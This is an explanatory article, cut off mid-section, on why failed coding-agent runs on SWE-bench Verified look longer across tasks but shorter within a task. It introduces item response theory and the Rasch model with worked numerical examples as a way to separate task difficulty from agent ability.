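# Item response theory and the link between run length and failure in coding-agent benchmarks

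## Coding agents, pass-fail records and run length

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by reading files, running commands and editing code, checking the result of each action before choosing the next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for success. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 such tasks, and many step-by-step records of agents' attempts at it are public. Failed attempts in those records tend to be longer than successful ones, but Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found that among attempts at the same task, the failed ones tend to be shorter. Differences in task difficulty probably explain the reversal. Difficulty can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated with item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a pupil's ability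 from the difficulty of an exam.

### Agents, scaffolds and steps

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold (or "framework" in some papers), gives the model instructions and tools, executes the commands it writes, returns the output, and enforces limits on time or money. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, so changing either makes a different agent. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the score. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller related benchmark, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that a later model, Claude 3.7, gained less from a custom scaffold, rising from 62.3% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

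Scaffolds can be simple. *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark page from the research group Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, describes a loop in which the model takes one action, then receives the output and a reminder of how many tokens (small chunks of text that models read and write) it has left. The model has a command line and two tools for changing files.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and its trajectory is the record of everything that happened in it. Run length is the number of steps in the run, but researchers count steps differently. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, describe a step in which the model writes a thought and a command, and the scaffold executes the command and adds the feedback. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, count the thought, the action and the result as separate steps, so a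 run of 20 steps by the first count could have nearly 60 by theirs. Percentage differences in length are therefore easier to compare across studies than absolute lengths. Length in tokens also grows faster than length in steps if the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every call. Token use then grows with roughly the square of the number of calls, so a run with twice as many steps can use about four times as many tokens.

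A run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit set by the scaffold. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task, and their scaffold automatically submitted any existing edits when a run exceeded that limit. Epoch AI's limits are far looser, at 2 million fresh tokens and 20 million tokens reread from a cache, and its runs seldom reach them except when a model gets stuck in a loop. A tight limit affects studies of run length because it causes some long failures by stopping the longest runs, which are then graded unfinished.

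### How SWE-bench Verified scores a run

Each of the 500 tasks began as a real issue, a bug report or request filed on GitHub against one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's maintainers resolved it by accepting a change that contained both a fix and tests. The agent receives the issue text and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The grader then applies the agent's patch (the set of edits it made) and runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the patch solves the problem. Tests that passed both before and after check whether the patch broke anything else. The run passes only if every test in both groups passes; otherwise it scores 0.

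Most of the tasks are small. Brand and Denain note that human annotators judged 39% of them to need less than 15 minutes from an experienced engineer and 52% to need between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three seemed to need more than four hours. Nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django.

A task's difficulty for agents has to be estimated from the agents' own results, because those human estimates are a poor guide at the extremes. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 19 agents and found 12 tasks that none of them solved, although each task needed at most ten changed lines in one file and annotators had estimated that it would take under an hour. In ten of the 12, the best agents misjudged where in the program's design the fix belonged or how far it should extend.

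The pass-fail record from SWE-bench Verified has flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one task from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a sound fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the human fixes from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. These are good reasons to distrust the benchmark as a ranking of the newest models. They are less damaging to the study of run length, but they mean that a task can have a low pass rate because its tests are unfair as well as because the bug is deep.

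A pass-fail score records little of what happens in a run, and runs of almost the same length can end differently. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs on the issue `django-15863`, both using the SWE-agent scaffold. The issue concerns a function that loses precision when it formats decimal numbers, and the fix is one line. Claude 4 Sonnet explored the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and passed in 37 steps. GPT-4 found the right file, then edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed in 36 steps.

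### From a leaderboard to a response matrix

A leaderboard summarizes each agent's results as a single number, the resolve rate, which is the share of the benchmark's tasks that the agent passes. SWE-bench also keeps all official submissions in a public repository, which records the tasks each one resolved. These records can be arranged as a response matrix, with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The average of a row is that agent's resolve rate, and the average of a column is the share of agents that pass that task, a crude measure of how easy the task is.

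AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a Stanford University laboratory that studies AI measurement, presents a matrix of 134 agents by 500 tasks, or 67,000 cells. Mehtiyev and Assunção use a smaller matrix that comes with trajectories. It covers 19 agents and 9,374 runs, slightly short of the full 9,500 because timeouts and infrastructure failures left gaps in three agents' rows. In their data, all agents fail 55 tasks and all pass 29. The other 416 tasks are contested, meaning that some agents pass them and others fail. Only contested tasks allow a comparison between passed and failed runs on the same task. Whether a task is contested depends on which agents are included, so some of the 55 may become contested if a very strong agent is added.

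The rows of such a matrix represent different kinds of system. The SWE-bench leaderboard includes simple loops alongside systems that make several attempts at a task and review them before submitting, so "one run" means something different for each. To compare models more directly, the SWE-bench team also runs many of them in one minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Each cell usually holds the result of a single run, although agents behave somewhat randomly. When Yang and colleagues ran the same agent six times on SWE-bench Lite, its average score moved little, but its results on individual tasks changed considerably, so some of the 1s in any matrix would have been 0s in another run.

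The response matrix also contains no run lengths. It includes the 1 and the 0 from the Django example, but not the lengths of 37 and 36. Relating length to outcome requires a second table of the same shape, with a step count in each cell.

### Should a developer stop long runs?

Failed runs cost money, and in the data of Mehtiyev and Assunção, 12.4% of all computation went to the 55 tasks that no agent solved. If long runs fail more often, stopping a run once it has gone on too long could reduce this expense. Early on, Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would do little for performance, and Majgaonkar and colleagues suggested that early stopping could save computation on "doomed attempts".

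Interest in the idea has grown since. *Termination Lag* (2026) lists several systems that cap an agent's turns or cost, or that predict from the trajectory whether a run will fail, along with recent studies that question how well such predictions support a decision to stop. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on finished trajectories and their test results, then used it to end runs that looked likely to fail. On SWE-bench Verified, it cut the cost per retained success by 4.5% while preserving 99% of the successful runs. On part of SWE-bench Pro, a costlier benchmark, the saving reached 31%, and 48% with a different base model. But the monitor uses a record of what the agent has done, which contains much more information than a step count. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length alone to flag failing runs.

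The case for a simple step limit depends on why long runs fail. A run may be long because it has gone wrong. Yang and colleagues found that an attempt to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. An agent in that sort of trouble can use many steps without making progress, so stopping it loses little. A run may also be long because the task is hard. Agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often, so a long run may be going as well as any run at that task does. In that case, a step limit would in effect give up on hard tasks. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) makes the related point that ending a run is an intervention and not merely a prediction. A developer needs to know what would have happened to long runs if they had continued, not just whether long runs fail.

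### Confounders, with a worked example

A confounder is a third factor that influences two quantities and so makes them correlate, even if neither affects the other. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and visits to swimming pools. For coding agents, the two quantities are run length and failure, and the suspected confounder is task difficulty.

Suppose one agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It takes 20 steps on every easy task and 40 on every hard one, whether it passes or fails.

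| Tasks | Steps per run | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 20 | 82 | 18 |
| 100 hard | 40 | 18 | 82 |

Within each row, length has nothing to do with the outcome. But a researcher who had only a list of runs would pool the rows and find that failed runs are on average 54% longer than passed ones. The 100 passed runs consist of 82 at 20 steps and 18 at 40, so they average (82 × 20 + 18 × 40) / 100 = 23.6 steps. The 100 failed runs consist of 18 at 20 steps and 82 at 40, so they average (18 × 20 + 82 × 40) / 100 = 36.4 steps.

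The pooled figure is useful for predicting failure but is a much weaker reason to stop runs. Someone who guessed "fail" for every 40-step run and "pass" for every 20-step run would be right 82% of the time. If the developer limits runs to 30 steps, the total falls from 6,000 steps to 5,000, but all 18 passes on hard tasks are lost, and the number of steps per pass rises from 60 to 61. A limit of 21 steps would look better, at 50 steps per pass, but only because it stops the hard runs sooner. Neither limit separates the 18 hard runs that would have passed from the 82 that would have failed, because all of them look the same at every step count.

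In real data, the runs usually come from many agents, so the agent, like the task, can be a confounder. A strong model in a scaffold that encourages thorough checking would produce runs that are both longer and more successful, which would make length appear to help. A fair test has to account for both the agent and the task.

The example was easy to untangle because its tasks came with labels. Real tasks have no labels apart from human estimates, which fail on the 12 small fixes. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that instead use a table of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is, on a common scale. It was developed in educational testing, where the standard references are Georg Rasch's 1960 book and Frederic Lord's 1980 book, and test-makers have used it for exams such as the SAT.

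Item response theory applies directly to coding agents. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as the test-takers and benchmark tasks as the exam problems, and its input is the response matrix. *Validity*, a chapter of the AI measurement textbook from Stanford's AIMS laboratory, explains that the models treat ability as a hidden cause of the responses. If difficulty confounds the link between run length and failure, and the matrix contains enough information to estimate each task's difficulty, a researcher could compare long and short runs at equal difficulty and check whether the 54% figure still holds.

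## Failed runs are longer across tasks and shorter within a task

The invented agent in the last example took the same number of steps on a given task whether it passed or failed, yet its failed runs averaged 54% longer. Majgaonkar and colleagues found gaps of similar size in three real agents, whose failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were also longer for all 19 agents they examined, but when they compared runs at the same task, the passed runs were usually longer. Both of their results come from the same collection of 9,374 runs, so different data can't explain the disagreement.

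### Early comparisons

A small study had already found signs that failed runs are longer. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) analyzed 40 runs from each of three agents, with only about ten successes per agent. RepairAgent, which repairs bugs in Java programs, averaged 40 steps in failed runs and 22 in successful ones. But its scaffold caps runs at 40 steps, so practically all of the failed runs must have reached the limit. OpenHands, with a limit of 100 steps, had a smaller gap. AutoCodeRover stops once it has applied a patch, without testing it, and its failed and successful runs had about the same average length. The gap therefore seems to depend partly on the stopping rule, because an agent that keeps trying until its tests pass will run longer when they never pass.

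Majgaonkar and colleagues used many more runs. They expected failed runs to be longer because a failing agent probably gets stuck and follows dead ends. Their three agents were OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, which specializes in gathering context from across a codebase. The table gives average run lengths on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, with each thought, action and result counted as a separate step.

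| Agent | Benchmark | Passed runs (steps) | Failed runs (steps) | Failed runs longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158.4 | 178.3 | 12.6% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152.0 | 180.1 | 18.5% |
| OpenHands | Lite | 61.0 | 79.9 | 31.0% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54.1 | 98.6 | 82.5% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87.2 | 136.5 | 56.6% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 146.6 | 220.9 | 50.7% |

Prometheus used GPT-4o on Lite and Devstral Medium on Verified, so its two rows really describe two agents.

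Failed runs also varied more in length. For OpenHands on Verified, the standard deviation was 81 steps among failures and 40 among successes. Majgaonkar and colleagues inferred that some runs fail fairly quickly, while others go on for a long time and behave unpredictably. A minority of very long runs can greatly raise an average, so the typical failed OpenHands run was probably less than 82.5% longer than the typical passed one. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly lopsided distribution in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with a median of 27 steps and a mean of 42.

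Each row of the table compares an agent with itself, which rules out differences between agents as an explanation but doesn't rule out differences between tasks. Because each agent has only one run per task, its passed runs and its failed runs are always on different tasks.

### The same agent on different tasks

Mehtiyev and Assunção took their runs from submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The 19 agents combine 8 scaffolds with 14 models, and each agent attempted each of the 500 tasks once, apart from a few missing runs. Six of the agents use the SWE-agent scaffold and six use OpenHands. The agents' resolve rates range from 15.1% to 79.2%.

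The first of their two comparisons, which they call Approach A, repeats the older method. For each agent, they compared the lengths of its passed and failed runs across all tasks. Failed runs were longer for every agent, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. These six agents give an idea of the spread:

| Model and scaffold | Failed runs longer by | Cliff's delta | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-32B in SWE-agent | 111.9% | 0.567 | 40.2% |
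| Kimi K2 in CodeSweep | 89.2% | 0.383 | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Sonar | 30.5% | 0.434 | 79.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent | 20.4% | 0.506 | 15.1% |
| Qwen-32B in Skywork | 18.9% | 0.173 | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 14.0% | 0.234 | 71.8% |

These gaps were statistically significant for all 19 agents (p < 0.001) under the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all of an agent's runs by length and tests whether failed runs rank higher than expected by chance.

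Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run is longer than a randomly chosen passed run, minus the chance that it is shorter. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to be longer, and a delta of 1 means every failed run is longer than every passed run. The lowest delta, 0.173, means the failed run is longer about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. The highest, 0.567, corresponds to about 78%. Delta depends only on which run is longer, not by how much, so a few enormous runs can't inflate it as they can an average. Claude 3 Opus has a modest gap of 20.4% but one of the highest deltas, so its failed runs are quite consistently longer, though not by much. CodeSweep with Kimi K2 has a far bigger gap but a lower delta.

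Two of the 19 agents are probably the same submissions that Majgaonkar and colleagues studied, since the number of tasks solved on Verified matches exactly. For those two, Mehtiyev and Assunção report gaps of 82.2% (OpenHands) and 17.5% (SWE-agent), against 82.5% and 18.5% in the earlier study. The close match suggests that the method of counting steps has little effect on the percentages. Because the submissions probably overlap, the newer study is not a fully independent confirmation of the older one.

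Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that Approach A doesn't control for task difficulty, and they looked for signs that difficulty was responsible. For each agent, they computed Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, between a task's resolve rate and the length of the agent's runs. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to −0.57, so all 19 agents tended to take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

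We would expect this if difficulty were the confounder, but it isn't proof. Agents fail hard tasks more often, so if failure itself lengthened runs, hard tasks would have longer runs on average even if difficulty had no other effect on length. Separate correlations for passed and failed runs would have been more informative than one per agent. The paper is suitably cautious in concluding that the longer failures "may partly reflect" the fact that agents fail on harder tasks.

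Sonar's agent, the strongest, failed 104 tasks, 55 of which no agent solved. More than half of its failed runs therefore have no passed run on the same task to compare with, and there is no way to tell from these data how long a successful run on those tasks would be.

### The same task with different agents

Approach B instead compares runs of the same task. For each of the 416 contested tasks, Mehtiyev and Assunção calculated the average length of the runs that passed and of the runs that failed, then took the difference.

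The passed runs now averaged 44.0 steps and the failed runs 39.6. The passed runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%). The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. The imbalance was far too large to attribute to chance (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹).

The paper describes the passed runs as 10.0% longer, but they are 11% longer than the failed runs. The 10% figure divides the difference of 4.4 steps by 44.0, the length of the passed runs, so it means that the failed runs are 10% shorter. The one-point discrepancy matters only when comparing the two approaches, which should use the same base. With passed runs as the base, failed runs are 14.0% to 111.9% longer in Approach A and 10.0% shorter in Approach B.

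The reversal is clear overall, but it is much less uniform than the original pattern. In Approach A, failed runs were longer for all 19 agents. In Approach B, more than a third of the tasks don't follow the overall trend. Some of these exceptions are presumably noise, since many of the averages rest on very few runs. For example, only three agents failed `django-15863`, the one-line fix from the previous section, so the average length of its failed runs is based on three runs, yet the task counts as much as one on which the agents split evenly.

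Approach B also depends more on how each scaffold records a step. In Approach A, an agent's runs all come from the same scaffold, so any quirk in how it counts steps affects passed and failed runs alike. In Approach B, the average for passed runs on a task may come mostly from OpenHands and the average for failed runs mostly from SWE-agent. Mehtiyev and Assunção list differences in editing tools and scaffold prompts among the influences they could not fully remove.

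### One confounder at a time

The larger problem with Approach B is that the passed and failed runs come from different agents. Strong agents supply most of the passes, so if they also tend to take more steps on every task, passed runs will be longer on most tasks even if length has no effect on success. The paper describes the method as "controlling for task difficulty but confounded by agent identity."

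They also write that a fair comparison has to control for both the task and the agent. Approach A controls only for the agent, and Approach B only for the task. Repeated runs of one agent on one task would control for both, but the collection has only one run for each pair. They add that without repeats, they can't tell a failure that would recur from one that was bad luck.

So "successful runs are longer" shouldn't replace "failed runs are longer" as a general rule about coding agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that length reflects both the difficulty of the task and the capability of the agent, and is an ambiguous signal of failure. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that the correlation between length and failure reverses once task difficulty is controlled, but don't mention that the agents differ. Zhao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study by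 Majgaonkar and colleagues, cite the reversal in almost the same words, also without the caveat about agents.

Still, Approach B seriously weakens the older interpretation that failed runs are longer mainly because agents get stuck. If that were true, we would expect failed runs to be at least somewhat longer than successful runs at the same task, but they were shorter. Differences between agents could be hiding the effect, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

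### Reading first and checking the work

Since length was ambiguous, Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at what the agents did at each step. They labeled steps by action and result, so an edit that caused a syntax error had a different label from a clean edit. Then they related three habits to the agents' resolve rates.

Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68). Claude 3 Opus, which had the lowest resolve rate, began editing immediately, while Claude Opus 4.5 typically made its first edit after about nine steps. The share of the first ten steps spent editing correlated even more strongly with resolve rate, but negatively (−0.78). Agents that devoted more of their runs to validation, such as running tests or scripts that reproduce the bug, also solved more tasks (0.50).

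Two 32-step runs on the task `astropy-13579` illustrate the difference. Kimi K2, in the CodeSweep scaffold, began by browsing the code, then tried a series of patches that failed before a test passed. GPT-4, in SWE-agent, made an edit at the first step and alternated between patches and errors for the rest of the run.

Trae, running a model called Doubao, solved 78% of the tasks even though it spent only 0.1% of its steps on validation. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that Doubao's patches are good enough not to need rounds of testing. They also cite a study of six models by Zhi Chen and others, in which the tests that agents wrote made little difference to whether they succeeded.

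These correlations have the same problem as Approach B. Each is computed across 19 agents, with one point per agent, so it shows that better agents have certain habits but not that the habits make them better. The agents also barely varied their habits from task to task. Across tasks of very different patch size, the strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation and the weak ones 12% to 19%. The authors see this failure to adapt to the task as a weakness in the agents. It also weakens the evidence, because if an agent nearly always reads first, its own runs rarely show what happens when it doesn't.

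For the same reason, the proposal to flag runs that start editing too early needs more testing. A monitor that uses the first ten steps might do well on this collection just by identifying the agent, which wouldn't help a developer who uses a single agent and needs to know which of its runs will fail.

### Later studies still pool

Researchers still compare failed and successful runs without holding both the task and the agent fixed, though some make a partial correction. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 long tasks, each divided into 5 to 15 rounds. In every round, a simulated user adds or changes requirements, and the agent continues from its own earlier code. The task ends at the first failure. Among attempts at the same round number, failing ones produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones.

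Comparing attempts at the same round removes one confounder, because conversations grow longer as a task goes on. But round 6 of one task may be much harder than round 6 of another, and the comparison also mixes agents that write very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 734,000 output tokens per task and Opus 4.7 about 50,000, nearly a fifteenfold difference, so a ratio of 3.1 could easily arise from which agents happened to fail. That ratio comes from round 6, which had 699 passes and only 54 failures. In the first round, which had 723 failures, the ratio was 1.1.

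Shen and colleagues present the ratio as a diagnostic observation, not a causal claim. They point out that a messy codebase left over from earlier rounds could cause both the failure and the extra effort.

In November 2026, Liu, Tan and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Beyond Task Success*. Their benchmark, TAE-Bench, covers more than coding. Its 191 tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code, and include jobs such as checking an expense claim against its receipts. They ran 27 models in the same scaffold, which removes one source of variation present in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study. For every model, failed runs had more tool calls and more rounds on average than successful ones (a round is one response from the model, which may contain several calls). In the median model, failed runs had 2.08 times as many rounds.

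This is Approach A again, with the model fixed and the tasks varying, and difficulty is again an obvious possible explanation. Liu and colleagues divide their tasks into 148 routine ones, where the model follows a known procedure, and 43 that require it to work out a strategy. All 27 models were less accurate and used more calls on the strategy tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 93.2% of the routine tasks with an average of 14.7 calls per run, and 65.1% of the strategy tasks with an average of 26.2. Pooling the two groups would make its failed runs look longer even if passed and failed runs had the same length within each group.

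How a run ends also affects its length, as it did for RepairAgent. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of the MiMo model on 52 tasks that both failed. The Pro version averaged 62 rounds and the Flash version 44. On the 26 tasks where both runs ended the same way, the averages were almost equal, at 51 and 50. Flash had the longer runs on the eight tasks where both submitted a wrong answer. Eight tasks are too few to establish much, but a time limit or a crash can clearly change the average length of failed runs.

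TAE-Bench would allow the same comparison as Approach B, since 166 of its 191 tasks are contested, but the result might well be different. Liu and colleagues examined 22 pairs of models from the same company in which one was clearly more accurate. On the tasks that both solved, the more accurate model used fewer calls in 19 of the pairs. If stronger models generally take fewer steps on this benchmark, passed runs would tend to be shorter than failed runs at the same task, and the reversal would not appear. The direction of a same-task comparison may therefore depend on which agents the study includes, and controlling for difficulty alone can't settle whether long runs fail more often.

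## Estimating ability and difficulty from passes and failures

With only one run for each agent and task, a researcher can't compare short and long runs by the same agent on the same task. Item response theory partly solves this by estimating each agent's ability (θ) from all of its results and each task's difficulty (b) from all agents' results on it. If these two estimates predict each run's chance of passing, a researcher can then test whether run length improves the prediction.

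### From a gap to a probability

The Rasch model is the simplest model in the family. It places agents and tasks on the same scale, and the chance of a pass depends only on the gap between them:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

| θ − b | Chance of passing | Odds of passing |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.05 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.14 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.72 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.39 |
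| 3 | 95% | 20.1 |

The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and their natural logarithm is the logit, the unit of the scale. In logits, the formula is ability minus difficulty, ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b. One extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.72 on every task. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting chance, so the same extra logit takes an agent from 50% to 73% on one task but only from 95% to 98% on another.

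The invented agent from the first section passed 82% of its easy tasks and 18% of its hard ones. The logits of these pass rates are ln(82/18) = 1.52 and ln(18/82) = −1.52, so the hard tasks are about 3.0 logits harder than the easy ones. Without labels to group the tasks, each cell of the matrix contains a single 1 or 0 instead of a pass rate, so we have to estimate ability and difficulty from the whole matrix.

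### The likelihood of a matrix

The likelihood of a proposed set of abilities and difficulties is the probability that the model gives to the exact pattern of passes and failures in the data. It is the product over all cells of P for each pass and 1 − P for each failure. For example, an agent at θ = 1 has a 0.73 chance of passing a task at b = 0 and a 0.27 chance of passing one at b = 2. The probability that it passes the easier task and fails the harder one is 0.73 × (1 − 0.27) = 0.53, while the probability of the reverse is (1 − 0.73) × 0.27 = 0.07.

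Maximum likelihood estimation works in the other direction. It keeps the results fixed and searches for the abilities and difficulties that make them most probable. In practice, programs maximize the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. With y = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the sum over all agents i and tasks j is

ℓ = Σ [ yᵢⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) − ln(1 + exp(θᵢ − bⱼ)) ]

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) derives the logic of the search from the slope of this function. The slope for an agent's ability, θ, is the number of tasks the agent passed minus the number expected under the current estimates. So θ should go up if the agent passed more tasks than expected and down if it passed fewer. A task's difficulty should go down if more agents passed it than expected and up if fewer did. The search ends when the expected number of passes equals the actual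 number for every agent and every task.

The passes and failures don't determine where zero lies on the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. The analyst has to set the zero by convention, for example by making the difficulties average zero or by setting one task's difficulty to zero.

The convention is harmless within a single fit, but it can mislead anyone who compares two fits. Zeileis (2024), in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, analyzed a mathematics exam that 729 students took in two groups, with partly different versions of the 13 questions. When he aligned the two scales at the first question, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. When he aligned them at a question that used the same template in both groups, only three clearly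 differed. A researcher who fitted the SWE-agent and OpenHands submissions separately would also have to choose where to align the scales before comparing a task's difficulty between the two scaffolds.

### Two agents, with the difficulties cancelled

We can compare two agents under the Rasch model without estimating any difficulty at all. Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 500 tasks, with these results:

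| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 250 | 60 |
| **A fails** | 20 | 170 |

Take any one task. The chance that A passes it and B fails it is P_A(1 − P_B), and the chance of the reverse is P_B(1 − P_A). Dividing the first by the second gives A's odds of passing over B's odds:

exp(θ_A − b) / exp(θ_B − b) = exp(θ_A − θ_B)

The difficulty b cancels, so "only A passes" is more likely than "only B passes" by the same factor on every task, whether easy or hard. The ratio of the total counts therefore estimates that factor. Here the estimate is 60/20 = 3, which gives θ_A − θ_B = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. On a task that B would pass half the time, A would pass 75% of the time.

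This estimate does not use the 420 tasks on which the agents agree. The resolve rates, 62% for A and 54% for B, include them. The difference between the logits of those rates is only 0.33, less than a third of the estimate. It is smaller because the resolve rate averages over tasks of very different difficulty, including many that both agents would almost always pass or almost always fail. On those tasks, even a large difference in ability has little effect on the chance of passing.

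The same argument works for two tasks across many agents. If 24 agents pass only task 1 and 8 pass only task 2, the abilities cancel and task 2 is harder by ln(24/8) = 1.10 logits. *Two-Item Testing* (Wright, 1998) gives a larger example with 1,000 people and two exam questions. In that example, 221 people got only the first question right and 81 got only the second right, so the second is harder by ln(221/81) = 1.00 logit. The raw success rates, 71.5% and 57.5%, would give a difference of only 0.62 logits. For longer tests, Wright suggests repeating the calculation for every pair of questions and averaging.

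In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) regarded this separation as the main attraction of his models. Critics such as B. F. Skinner had complained that psychological testing dealt only with groups. Rasch answered that a separable model lets us compare two people without assuming anything about the population they come from. That is useful for a leaderboard, where the population is whatever agents people chose to submit.

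### Why totals are enough

The Rasch model is also unusual in that an agent's total number of passes contains all the information its row provides about its ability, so knowing which tasks it passed doesn't improve the estimate. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic.

To see why, write out the probability of one agent's whole row, where S is its total number of passes:

exp(θS − Σ yⱼbⱼ) / Π(1 + exp(θ − bⱼ))

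The ability θ appears only where it multiplies S and in the denominator, which is the same for every row of results. So two agents that each pass 250 of the same 500 tasks get the same θ, even if one of them passed much harder tasks. That agent must also have failed easier tasks, and in the Rasch model the unexpected passes and unexpected failures offset each other exactly.

Suppose two tasks have difficulties −1 and 1, and we know that an agent passed exactly one of them. The chance that it passed the easier one is e / (e + 1/e) = 88%, whatever the agent's ability, so we learn nothing more about its ability from knowing which one it passed.

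By the same reasoning, a task's pass count contains all the information about its difficulty. If every agent attempts every task, the Rasch model ranks agents in the same order as their resolve rates and tasks in the same order as their pass rates. The model also estimates the spacing between them and provides a common scale when agents have attempted different sets of tasks.

The Spearman correlations in the previous section depend only on how tasks rank by resolve rate and by run length. If Mehtiyev and Assunção had fitted a Rasch model to a complete matrix and used its difficulties instead of resolve rates, every correlation would therefore have kept its size and changed sign. Their matrix was 98.7% complete, so the sizes would have been nearly identical. The Rasch model could not have revealed the confounder any better than the pass rates did.

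### Four agents and six tasks

The following matrix is small enough to fit with a pocket calculator.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Passes** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

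Estimation usually starts from the logit of each total. Agent A has five passes and one failure, so it starts at ln(5/1) = 1.61. B starts at ln(4/2) = 0.69, C at −0.69 and D at −1.61. The sign is reversed for tasks because more passes mean lower difficulty. Tasks 1 and 2 start at −ln(3/1) = −1.10, tasks 3 and 4 at 0, and tasks 5 and 6 at 1.10.

These starting values don't yet make the expected totals match the actual ones. For agent A, they imply chances of passing of 0.94 on tasks 1 and 2, 0.83 on tasks 3 and 4, and 0.63 on tasks 5 and 6, which add up to 4.79 expected passes. A passed 5, so its ability estimate should rise. The Newton-Raphson method divides the shortfall, 0.21, by the sum of P(1 − P) over the six tasks, 0.86. This gives a step of 0.24, which moves A from 1.61 to 1.85.

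The procedure adjusts the other agents' abilities in the same way. It then holds the abilities fixed while it adjusts the task difficulties, and alternates between the two until the estimates stop changing, as *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* describes. For this matrix, it settles at abilities of 2.26, 1.04, −1.04 and −2.26, and difficulties of −1.81, 0 and 1.81. Agent A's chances of passing each task are now 0.98 in the first pair, 0.91 in the second and 0.61 in the third, which add up to 5 over all six tasks.

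Tasks 5 and 6 end with the same difficulty because the estimate depends only on how many agents pass a task, not on which ones. Only the best agent passes task 5, and only the second-best passes task 6.

If all four agents had failed a seventh task, its estimated difficulty would have risen without limit, because a harder task always makes four failures more probable. Likewise, the estimate for a task that every agent passes falls without limit. Some programs delete such tasks, while others, including the one in *TopicResponse* (2016), a study of online courses, adjust the count slightly to keep the estimate finite. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, this affects the 84 uncontested tasks. The unsolved ones are harder than the rest, but we can't determine from the matrix by how much.

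### Joint and conditional estimation

The procedure just described is called joint maximum likelihood because it estimates agents and tasks together. It goes back to Allan Birnbaum's work in 1968. It is fast, easy to understand, and works for almost any item response model. But its estimates are biased, and more data may not remove the bias.

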